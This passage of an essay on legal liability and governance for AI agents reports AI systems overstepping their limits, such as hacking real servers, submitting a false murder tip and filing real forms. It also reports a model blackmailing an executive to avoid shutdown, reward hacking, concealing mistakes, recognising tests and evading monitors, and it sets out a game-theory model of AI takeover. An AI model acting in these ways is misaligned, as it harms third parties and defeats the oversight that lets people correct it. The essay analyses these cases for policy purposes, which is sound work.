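Negligence usually covers only risks that a reasonable person would have foreseen, and developers cannot predict everything a trained model will do. A company could therefore argue that nobody could have expected its agent's behaviour.

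Gervais and Nay reply that a company need not have foreseen the exact event. Under the American Model Penal Code, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A company that puts an agent in charge of something dangerous, knowing that agents find ways around obstacles, may be reckless even if it could not predict how this one would do so. Avoiding tests in order to plead ignorance later would not help the company, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

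Published research also makes this defence harder to use. In another experiment by Gervais and Nay, two agents negotiated a software licence in 100 simulated sessions. The agents invented budget limits and costs to get better terms, though their instructions did not mention such tactics. A company that knows about results like these can hardly claim to be surprised when its negotiating agent lies to a supplier.

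There will still be some harm that nobody could fairly be expected to foresee. Strict liability would at least compensate the victims, as it does when a wild animal escapes from a careful keeper and hurts someone. Gervais and Nay accept something close to it in particular cases. They also suggest making it a crime to deploy a dangerous system recklessly, even if it hurts no one.

If an AI agent causes a death and no human was reckless, the family may receive money without anyone being guilty of a crime. This already happens with many fatal accidents, though some people will find it intolerable. Convicting the agent would not obviously be better for the family. Gervais and Nay reject criminal guilt for machines because nobody can punish, deter or shame them.

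### Many contributors

Several companies usually contribute to a single agent. One trains the model, another adapts it for business correspondence, and a third sells it as a service to the construction company whose email accused the mayor. Ayres and Balkin would give each company a duty that matches its role, much as the law does with companies that contribute to a finished product. Gervais and Nay would similarly make developers responsible for the model's design and training, deployers for where they use it and with what safeguards, and users for how far they rely on it. Without such a division, each party could blame the agent's autonomy.

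Dividing responsibility is much harder if nobody can tell which system caused the harm. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that AI systems have no bodies and can copy themselves, split and merge. Even today, what looks like one agent is often several copies running on different models. The construction company's agent might have passed the drafting to a marketing firm's agent, which asked a third agent for background on the mayor. If none of the companies kept records, the mayor could not show where the bribery story came from.

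Gervais and Nay want regulators to require companies to keep logs and to record which version of a system was running. They would also let courts assume the worst about a company that cannot explain its own system, which would give companies another reason to keep these records. But the mayor would still have to work out which companies to sue.

A simpler approach would let the mayor claim the full amount from the construction company, which used the agent and whose name was on the email. The company could then try to recover the money from its suppliers. Because it chose them and has contracts with them, it could find out which agent invented the bribe much more easily than the mayor could.

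## What tests and incidents show about AI behaviour

AI developers keep the kind of records the mayor would need, at least of their own tests. A transcript of a test contains everything the model wrote, every tool it requested and every result it received. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI searched transcripts like these and published some of the worst behaviour they found.

Their reports help to show whether AI systems do things that the maker of an ordinary product would not expect and that ordinary product controls would miss. The four positions differ on this question.

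### A false tip about a murder

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, by having it invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. The model filled in the form and submitted it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," as quoted in Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It left the name and contact fields empty.

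The tip did very little damage. The police later found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. They looked for it only because Anthropic told them about it on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from*, 2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it, and the authorities criticised the company for the delay (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026).

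Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite this case in support of their view, since ordinary spam sorting stopped the tip. But the police did not learn from this that a company's software was sending them false evidence. If the model had also made up a name and phone number, a detective might have spent an afternoon investigating the tip.

Vague instructions probably explain most of what happened. The model had to do something typical of each page, and on a tips page that means sending a tip. No restriction prevented this, and the false tip served no further purpose. Still, almost any person given the same assignment would have left the form alone without being told, just as Hadfield's worker walks around the vase. A company that tests agents on the open web has to state limits that it would never need to explain to a temporary worker.

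### Working around restrictions

Anthropic described the case, along with others, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* on October 9, 2026. It sorted the Claude models' behaviour into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on somebody else's server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data that required an access token or a fee, and getting around limits in their own tool for opening web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and left the organisations' names out of the report. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

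A Korean summary by 박정환 (2026), *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, gives more detail. In one test, a model called Claude Mythos Preview had to run a scientific analysis with a public tool hosted by a university. The tool returned an error, so the model exploited a flaw in the university's server and ran its calculation there. In another, a model got past the access control on a local government's website to get map data. A third model could not open a practice form and filled in the real one.

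Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 real visa applications, all incomplete, to the State Department in May and August. Anthropic did not name the agency, so the number is somewhat uncertain.

The models were searching the web, analysing data or filling in forms, which is what people buy agents for. These tasks were all unrelated to hacking. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

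Anthropic attributes this persistence to mistakes in the practice environments where developers reward models for completing tasks. A model may earn the reward by exploiting a loophole, which researchers call reward hacking. It can then learn that getting around restrictions is rewarded, and do the same elsewhere. Anthropic tries to filter out such cases during training but does not catch them all. On this account, the model has learned how to finish tasks but has learned less well which methods are off limits, so its persistence does not require a secret aim.

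According to 박정환, Anthropic thinks the tests could have prevented some of the failures by stating the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network more clearly. It also accepts that people give agents vague tasks every day. So even where vague instructions do explain a failure, that is little reassurance to anyone who plans to use an agent outside a laboratory.

Most of the known cases come from tests, but this does not show that tests cause the behaviour. Anthropic runs a single test task hundreds or thousands of times, so rare behaviour has many chances to appear. It also looked at its tests first, and has since begun searching records of its staff's use of Claude. It also heard about one workaround from the operator of a small web service that the models had been using. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal tests until it has checked their security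 and monitoring.

### Break-ins during security exercises

Anthropic considers an earlier group of incidents much more serious. AI companies test how well their models can hack by setting them exercises on simulated networks. In four cases, Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had given them access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. As is normal in such tests, the models also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its released products.

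Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5, one of its most powerful models, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside parties installed the package, and the model used it to get into a security company's systems, according to SecurityWeek, a trade publication.

Anthropic found three of the four incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a batch of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic noticed the batch in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and that it had commissioned to investigate. The batch contained a fourth computer break-in, from January, which Anthropic had taken about seven months to discover despite having a written record of everything its product did. Anthropic then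 widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Automatic checks picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the* presents the incidents as a plain security failure. The testers wrongly told the model that it was in a simulation, and it acted accordingly. Huang would presumably agree, since he described the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents partly as poor containment. This view is surely right about how the models reached real systems, because a properly closed network would have prevented all of these break-ins.

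The false belief that the targets were simulated does not fully explain why the models kept attacking. Anthropic tested this by editing a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, then letting Mythos 5 continue. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm, but Anthropic reports that it "still took offensive actions". If the false belief had been the whole explanation, correcting it should have stopped the attack. The experiment is limited because a model that has already read that it is in a simulation may take any contrary hint as part of the exercise.

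The evidence for hostile intent is weak too. The models only tried to solve the exercises, and in some cases they tried to stop. They did not coordinate with other agents or hide what they had done. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to attack anything, and says that models trained since behave considerably differently.

Another incident is harder to blame on a faulty connection, because the testers left internet access on deliberately, as was their normal practice at the time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways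 that affected real people and organisations. It did not do so in the other 34 runs, although it had the same access. Ordinary products seldom fail like this. A car with a badly designed brake will usually fail again under the same conditions, and engineers can take it apart to find out why.

Both organisations responded mostly with controls on things. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor the company built, which looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. While checking its other tests, Anthropic found several set-up faults that models had used, though none had led to damage outside the tests.

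### OpenAI's reports

OpenAI disclosed six more cases of AI misbehavior on September 16, besides the Hugging Face break-in, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior and vows to track it more* (2026). All six happened during training or testing. They included made-up data, actions without permission and attempts to conceal mistakes, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI promised to report such incidents more systematically, including attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems.

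Two companies that train their models separately have therefore found similar problems, so the cause is less likely to be a quirk of one company's methods. Concealment is perhaps the most worrying item on OpenAI's list, because audits and monitoring depend on accurate records. It need not involve any wish to deceive, since training will reward hidden failures and successes equally if the people or programs that grade a model's work cannot tell them apart.

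But the companies decided what to look for and what to publish, so although their reports show that these things happen, they are much weaker evidence of how often.

### Blackmail in an imaginary office

Experiments can measure how often a model does something, because researchers can repeat the same situation many times. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several developers. Each model was an email agent at a fictional company, with a harmless business goal. In some versions the company planned to replace the model, and in others the company's goals conflicted with the model's.

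In one test run, Claude Opus 4 read emails suggesting that an executive was about to shut it down, and others revealing that he was having an affair. The model threatened to expose him. According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of the tested scenarios, and other companies' models behaved similarly, often against explicit instructions.

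The experiment tested whether models from leading companies would ever blackmail someone without being asked to, and found that they would. The 96% figure doesn't measure how often an agent would do this in a real office, because the researchers put the threat and the secret side by side in the agent's inbox and removed most of its other options for avoiding the threat. Critics reasonably object that few real inboxes look like this.

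Anthropic later traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, as reported in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. This explanation is plausible because a machine that learns of its own shutdown and finds a compromising secret is a familiar plot, and a model trained on enormous amounts of text has learned how such plots continue. Even if the model is only imitating a story, it could still harm the executive, because an agent with a working email account sends real emails.

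Reward hacking is a rival explanation here too. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of a model it had trained on real coding tasks. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do this, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. The study links this wider misbehaviour to cheating on the coding tasks. Stories about evil machines may have shaped what the model did after it started cheating, so both explanations can be partly true.

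Newer experiments examine less dramatic behaviour. In a follow-up, Anthropic describes agents that altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person who was acting for them. Some appeared to be trying to protect another model or influence an evaluation. An agent in an accounts department has far more chances to alter a record than to blackmail an executive, so these tests are probably a better guide to everyday risk.

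### Training that works, up to a point

Some training reduces this behaviour sharply. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues tried several methods on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though the training was about other people's choices. Training on documents about Anthropic's rules of conduct for Claude and on stories in which AI systems behave well also helped.

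The effect of the stories fits the imitation theory, since they gave the model well-behaved machines to imitate. The effect of the advice training fits less well, because the training apparently taught the model something about right and wrong that carried over from people's problems to its own.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model directly on cases resembling the test. Its score on that test improved, but it did no better on separate audits. Buyers and regulators therefore have good reason to be suspicious of a single impressive score, particularly if the developer knew the test in advance.

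Claude Haiku 4.5 was the first Claude model to get a perfect score on the evaluation that had exposed the blackmail, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Haiku 4.5 Achieves Perfect Alignment Evaluation Score*. The same model sent the Philadelphia police the false tip about a murder it knew nothing about. Both results can be accurate, because refusing to blackmail an executive is a different skill from recognising a form that nobody should submit. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

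### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. The deception worked for years because product testing assumes that a product behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that code on purpose, and investigators could eventually find it, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it to.

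*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two newest models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of the company's alignment tests, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. This suggests that vague instructions were part of the cause, though most employers would expect staff to mention a missing file without being told to.

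OpenAI also published a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

Showing signs of recognising a test is not the same as behaving differently because of it. But the blackmail study found a difference. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. A developer who saw only the second group would have been badly misled. (The model reached its own conclusions, so other differences between the runs may have contributed.)

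In the hacking exercises the effect may have been the opposite, because a model that mistakes real computers for simulated ones has less reason to hold back. Believing that nothing is real can therefore make a model look safer than it is in one test and more dangerous than it is in another, so testers cannot correct for this by lowering every score.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Matthew Butterick, a programmer and lawyer who represents plaintiffs in eight copyright cases against AI companies, has argued since 2024 that failed alignment is much more likely to cause a catastrophe than "sci-fi-style malignant agency". In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) thinks events are starting to support this view. He finds it plausible that AI systems will hack their way out of their containers, because it has already happened, but less plausible that they will design a supervirus. He thinks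 films about murderous machines frighten people without leading to any realistic policy.

The incidents so far fit Butterick's account well. The models were working on tasks people had given them, and no published case shows one pursuing a long plan against people. Some of the experiments fit it less well, since blackmailing an executive to avoid replacement looks more like self-interest. Failed alignment is still a serious problem, because the fifteen parties that installed the malicious package would have been no worse off if the model had been hostile to them.

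Researchers could test their explanations by experiment, as well as matching them to cases. Anthropic could repeat the task in which the model ran its calculation on the university's server a few hundred times, changing one thing at a time. It could add a sentence forbidding the use of any system except the named tool. If the break-ins stopped, vague instructions were the main cause. Or it could tell the model that the server was real and that scientists were using it. If that stopped the break-ins, the model had been treating the job as an exercise.

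The test of intention that O'Keefe and colleagues propose for courts would also help show whether a model was pursuing a goal or replaying a pattern from its training text. A goal-directed model would go back to the tool if it started working again, look for another way into the server if engineers repaired the flaw, and stop trying to get in if the user cancelled the analysis. A model replaying a pattern would be less sensitive to such changes.

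Imitation is the most expensive explanation to check, because a developer would have to train two versions of a model that differ only in whether their training data includes stories about scheming machines. If only the version trained on those stories misbehaved, that would be strong evidence for imitation. Adding stories of good behaviour later, as Kutasov and colleagues did, is cheaper but proves less, because good examples could counteract bad behaviour whatever its cause.

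Poor security explains how a model's output reached a real server, and is largely compatible with the other explanations, which address why the model produced that output. A company can fix its security without understanding the model's behaviour, which is a strong practical argument for starting there. But this works only if the agent can do its job inside a closed network, which is impossible for an agent that books hotels.

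### Why nobody can yet compare agents with employees

The available numbers do not show whether an AI agent breaks rules more often than the person it replaces.

The first difficulty in estimating how often AI systems overstep is choosing which runs to count. Four break-ins were found in 481 million transcripts, but only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed any sign of internet access, and many of the 481 million had nothing to do with hacking. In the British test, the model had both internet access and a hacking task, and it overstepped in about one run in five. Neither rate applies to an agent doing unrelated work, such as sorting invoices.

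*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures closer to ordinary use. It states that the company's monitors found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002%. A completion is a single output from the model, and one task can take hundreds. If a task took 300 completions, and attempts to get around restrictions were spread evenly at one in 10,000, about 3% of tasks would contain one. The true share could be far lower, since the published rate is an upper limit and the attempts probably cluster in a few difficult tasks. But the monitors will have missed some attempts.

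Figures on misconduct by employees are less complete than those on AI. A bank has no transcript of everything its clerks did last year. It knows only about the misconduct that somebody discovered, and clerks who alter records usually try to hide it. No one has put several hundred office workers through the blackmail scenario, with a real fear of losing their jobs and a manager's secret in their inbox, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve such a test.

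Even reliable rates of misconduct for both people and AI would need careful comparison. A dishonest clerk is one person in one branch, and the bank can dismiss them. Thousands of copies of a model may be working at once with the same tendency, so a rate that looks tolerable for a single agent could mean many incidents in one afternoon. But a developer that finds the cause can retrain the model and correct every copy it runs, which no employer can do with staff.

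Researchers could make a more modest comparison by giving office workers and AI agents the same dull assignment, such as filling in a practice form that will not load, with the real form one click away. They could then count how many in each group stop and ask what to do.

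## Which controls on people would work on machines

Employers have long relied on references, spending limits and the threat of dismissal when trusting staff with money and keys, without needing statistics on misconduct. Society added licences, courts and prisons. These controls depend on ordinary facts about people, several of which are not true of AI agents.

| Control | What it relies on in people | What is different about an AI agent |
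|---|---|---|
| Identification | One body and one lasting identity | Its operator can copy, split or merge it |
| Licensing | The person who passed the exam does the work | An update or a new tool can change it overnight |
| Supervision | A manager can follow the work and ask about it | It can take thousands of steps before anyone looks |
| Limited authority | Staff mostly keep to their remit | Software can enforce the limit, but each copy may get its own |
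| Liability and insurance | People fear losing what they own | Only the people behind it have anything to lose |
| Punishment | Prison and disgrace are painful | Nobody knows whether any penalty would deter it |
| Rights | People gain from a system that protects them too | It owns nothing and cannot enforce a bargain |

### Number plates for agents

In the online publication AI Frontiers, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a system of agent identifiers that resembles number plates on cars. Twenty-five people from universities, AI companies, industry and regulators worked it out at a workshop that August. For example, a small firm that wants its agent to order forty desks would register the agent with an independent registry. The registry would record the firm as the responsible party and issue an identifier that does not reveal the firm's name. The agent would send this identifier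 to the furniture shop with the order. If the order turned out to be fraudulent, the shop could find out through the registry who was responsible.

The firm also files a profile of the agent, listing the models it runs on, the tests they have undergone, what the agent may do and who authorised it. How much of this gets checked depends on the risk. The shop might only confirm that the identifier exists, or check nothing, while a bank could refuse to transfer a large sum until it had seen the authorisation. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive details and release them only through a legal process.

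Agents can split, merge and copy themselves, so the registry would have to track their ancestry. It would also have to cover both agents that exist for 20 milliseconds and those that last 20 years. Tying each agent to a principal makes this easier. If two copies of the firm's agent order the same desks, the firm is responsible for both copies, so nobody needs to decide whether they are one agent or two.

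The scheme is voluntary and could start without a new law, but like Rajagopalan's registration proposal, it depends on businesses turning away unregistered agents. Hadfield and her co-authors suggest stricter requirements for activities such as opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials. These seem the right place to start, since fairly few businesses control access to them.

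*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) borrows from company law to propose three tiers of registration for agents. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration gives it a defined legal form and, as an incentive, offers legal protections to those who register it. Full registration requires a bond, which is money set aside in advance to pay for harm, and an agreed way of settling disputes. The registry would run on a blockchain, a shared record that no single organisation keeps, and a program would hold the bond.

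One of the incentives is limited liability, which caps what owners can lose. This could attract many owners but leave victims with less money. As a safeguard, Werbach would still let courts hold the people behind a registered agent liable. Courts rarely do this for companies, so the bond is probably more dependable, but an owner who stopped at the second tier would not have to post one.

### Licensing something that changes

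A licence for an AI agent would have to cover a particular combination of model, instructions and tools, and lapse when any of them changed substantially. A surgeon changes little in the month after qualifying, but in that time an agent might be given a new model, new instructions and access to a hospital's pharmacy. Ning and Ding propose reassessing a system after a major software update, after a sustained period of use such as 12 months, or when users report that their relationship with it has changed.

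Machines are easier to examine than people in one respect, because an examiner can put the same model through a thousand versions of an emergency, which no medical board could do with a surgeon. But some models recognise tests, so good results might mostly show how the model behaves when it is being tested.

Licences also discipline people after the exam, because a doctor who loses a licence can lose a career. An AI agent has no career, so the threat would have to work on its developer. It could work very well, since withdrawing one model's licence would stop every copy and all the income from them. But a regulator might hesitate to stop every copy at once, because a hospital that can stay open after one doctor is struck off might have to close if it lost a model that runs half its departments.

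### The delegate who knows more

Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, which is what goes wrong when one person delegates work to another. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies it to AI. One of its main causes is that the delegate knows more than the person who delegates. A job applicant knows their own weaknesses better than the employer does, and after hiring them, the employer may struggle to tell whether they did the work well. A company that buys a general-purpose AI assistant for a specialised job is in the same position as the employer.

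Kolt describes a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user can easily check the profit, but would find it much harder to check whether the agent earned it by selling good products or by deceiving customers. An agent that pursues the measurable goal may sacrifice honest dealing. The instruction also leaves open which websites the agent may use, when it must ask for permission and whether it may delegate work to other agents.

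The usual ways to control a delegate are to align their incentives with the principal's, monitor the work and enforce the agreement. Kolt doubts that these will be enough for agents that operate at great speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. The law also requires human agents to tell their principals important facts that they know or should know. That duty is hard to transfer to AI, because researchers cannot yet reliably establish what a model "knows" or whether it reports it accurately.

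But in one way an operator can know more about an AI agent's work than an employer knows about an employee's, because the agent can leave a complete transcript. Operators don't have enough people to read these transcripts, so Anthropic used AI to search its own. Automatic monitors like this are fast enough to keep up with agents, but someone has to check the monitors too.

Reading the record afterwards does not help if the damage is permanent. Kolt quotes a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener about machines whose actions are too "fast and irrevocable" for people to intervene. So human approval is most useful just before an agent does something irreversible, such as deleting records or sending money abroad.

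For slower oversight, Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers publish "model deployment cards", perhaps every quarter, about how their models behave after release. A card could give the number of escape attempts, how often models cheated on tasks and any signs of collusion between agents. Developers already have most of this data. The cards would help regulators notice trends, but their accuracy would depend on companies counting their own failures honestly.

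### Limited authority

A company might let a junior buyer spend up to £5,000 without asking. A spending limit like this transfers to machines better than any other control, because the bank's software can enforce it. With people, a company relies more on the buyer's honesty and on the accounts department noticing anything odd.

However, copying an agent creates a loophole. If ten copies can each spend £5,000, the company has authorised £50,000, possibly without realising it. So the limit has to apply to the company's account and cover every agent that draws on it, including any that the company's agents have brought in.

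Payment limits can also stop an agent from building up wealth, though most of the new payment systems for agents were not designed for that purpose. Hadfield and her co-authors suggest restricting the kinds of transactions agents can make and freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. They also warn that if the restrictions are too strict, agents might turn to cryptocurrencies, where payments are irreversible and nobody checks identities. Developers could train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person explicitly asks for it, but that control would again depend on training.

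It can also be unclear whose limits an agent should follow. An employee usually has one employer. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, points out that an AI agent gets instructions from the company that trained the model, the one that hosts it, the one that built the product and the user. An airline's agent acts for the airline, even though it may seem to be working for the passenger when it finds them a flight for under $300. The paper argues that AI cannot give any one of these parties undivided loyalty, and that an agent which obeyed only its user would be dangerous. It concludes that the company providing the service should take full responsibility for what the agent does. Many providers instead use their terms of service to limit what customers can claim.

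### The arithmetic of deterrence

Making someone liable is not enough to deter them. In the standard economic account, which goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 work, a penalty deters a calculating person only if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the gain.

Suppose the owner of an online shop could make an extra £10,000 by having an agent write fake reviews, with a 5% chance of getting caught. To deter this, the penalty would have to exceed £200,000, because 5% of £200,000 is £10,000. But an owner who has only £50,000 cannot lose more than that, however large the fine, so the expected loss is £2,500 and the fraud is still worth committing. Economists call people who cannot pay the full penalty "judgment-proof".

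An agent makes this worse because it can repeat the fraud at little expense. If it did so 100 times before anyone investigated, the owner would gain £1 million. If each fraud carried a separate 5% risk of detection, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one would be detected. Even then, the owner would lose only the original £50,000 and whatever part of the £1 million the court could find.

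Better detection is one solution. If registration and good records raised the chance of getting caught for a single fraud from 5% to 25%, the owner's expected loss would be £12,500, so the same £50,000 would be enough to deter them. Identifiers therefore reduce the penalty needed to deter people, as well as helping victims find someone to sue.

There is a good argument for compulsory insurance or prior approval when the possible harm far exceeds the owner's wealth. Insurance ensures that victims are paid, but it does not deter anyone by itself, because the insurer bears the loss. It makes owners more careful only if the insurer charges more for risky agents, requires spending limits or refuses cover. Insurers need information to do this, and Werbach expects registration to provide it, so that an insurance market could grow without a government mandate. But insurers often refuse to cover deliberate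 fraud, so insurance is a better answer to carelessness than to fake reviews.

Prior approval can prevent harm, so it can work even when the owner could not pay for the damage. But it also delays careful owners, and the approving body may make mistakes. Prior approval is easier to justify for an agent that controls a hospital's medicines than for one that buys desks.

Most people do not weigh the gain against the risk of being caught before deciding whether to cheat, and many would refuse even if they were sure to get away with it. An AI henchman of the kind O'Keefe and colleagues describe might make that calculation every time.

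### What could deter the machine itself?

So far the penalties have fallen on people. A second article by Kolt, *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), lists penalties that could fall on an agent. Authorities could deregister it, ban it from certain activities, confiscate its assets, modify it or destroy it. But developers and users may not want to build agents that can lose business in this way, and nobody knows whether such threats would influence an agent's behaviour. If the agent were more capable than people, authorities might also be unable to carry out the threats.

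Unlike the other controls, modification can work without deterring anything. A developer can retrain a model and test whether the unwanted behaviour has gone, whereas a judge can only hope that prison will change a burglar. Retraining is closer to repair than to punishment, and for today's systems it is usually more useful than punishment.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that punishment would fail against more advanced AI for a different reason. They consider future systems that make long-term plans, have goals that differ at least partly from those of people, and are powerful enough that people would lose a lot by fighting them. The law treats such a system as property. An owner whose AI shared 40% of the owner's goals would want to replace it with one that shared 80%, so the AI would expect to be switched off or retrained however it behaved. A legal penalty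 would add nothing to the threat it already faced.

They model the situation as a game. For people, "attack" means switching the AI off, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI, it means permanently disempowering people. In each cell, the first number is the AI's payoff and the second is the people's.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
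| **AI leaves people alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to people. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two sides whose self-interest leaves both worse off.

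A right not to be deleted may not solve the problem. People could still make the AI work for them, but would have to treat it better. The AI would obey only if it got more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people would prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone only if they kept more than 3,000. If the total is 5,000, a split of 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for people works. But if a one-sided attack caused slightly greater losses, so that the total was 3,999, no split would meet both conditions. People could also gain by taking the right away later, and an AI that foresaw this would not rely on it.

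Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Each side would gain because it values what it gets more than what it gives up. In their example, both gain 3 from every trade, so after 1,667 trades each has 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. A court can enforce a contract for a vaccine, but a single contract promising peace would not work, because if one side destroyed the other, the victim could not sue and there might be no court left.

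The evidence that trade encourages peace comes from studies of people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

Salib and Goldstein argue that rights also make punishment possible. An AI that owns money can pay a fine, and one that earns an income can lose permission to trade, so courts can match the penalty to the offence. Unlike O'Keefe and colleagues, they think duties would have little force without rights.

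### Objections to the trading argument

The figure of 1,667 is based on the last trade being worth as much as the first. Salib and Goldstein say that if later gains counted for less, more trades would be needed, but more trades would be enough only if the value of each fell very slowly. If each trade were worth 1% less than the one before, the total would never exceed 300. For the total to pass 5,000, the decline would have to be less than 0.06% per trade. The numbers are only illustrative, and real trades might be much larger, but the argument does depend on the AI caring a great deal about the distant future.

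Mutual attack is also a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking first. An AI that expected to earn 5,001 from trade would choose peace only if it were about 99.9% sure that people would not attack. If it expected to earn 10,000, a one in six chance that they would not attack would be enough. Salib and Goldstein accept that both sides need a way to coordinate, and think that granting AIs legal rights would signal that people intended to cooperate.

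People would also need to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the idea that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse at a job than you are. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work, so she pays an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that cared only about finding prime numbers might pay people to maintain its computers. But an AI, unlike a lawyer, can copy itself. If it ran short of energy instead of time, and people used energy that it wanted, keeping them alive might take energy worth more to it than their work. Salib and Goldstein concede that their scheme would then fail.

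A dangerous system could also use its property to buy weapons, computing power or political influence. They would therefore deny AI systems any right to copy themselves and any broad right to privacy. The law could also forbid AI systems to improve their own abilities without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much an offence helped the AI to gain power, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. Kolt warns that rights could still backfire, because companies have used their legal status to shape the law in their favour.

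The biggest drawback of granting AIs rights may be the loss of existing controls. If an AI could sue anyone who destroyed it, its developer could no longer freely switch it off or replace it, which are for now the simplest remedies for a faulty model. Salib and Goldstein class today's systems as weak enough for people to control without granting them rights. An AI that could defeat people with little loss to itself would have no reason to trade with them. The argument applies to the wide range of systems in between. Because people may not notice when AI enters that range, Salib and Goldstein would rather grant rights too early than too late. That would mean giving up a lot of control before, as far as anyone knows, any such AI exists.

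### Matching the control to the system

A chess program and an agent that runs a power station do not need the same controls. Ning and Ding would score each system as minimal, moderate or deep on four dimensions: computing, physical action, social relationships and thinking. They would then use the scores to place it in one of three groups. A factory robot arm would need strict safety certification and product liability. The maker and operator of a robot that cares for elderly people and forms bonds with them would have duties of care. Future systems that scored deep on all four dimensions could receive limited legal personhood.

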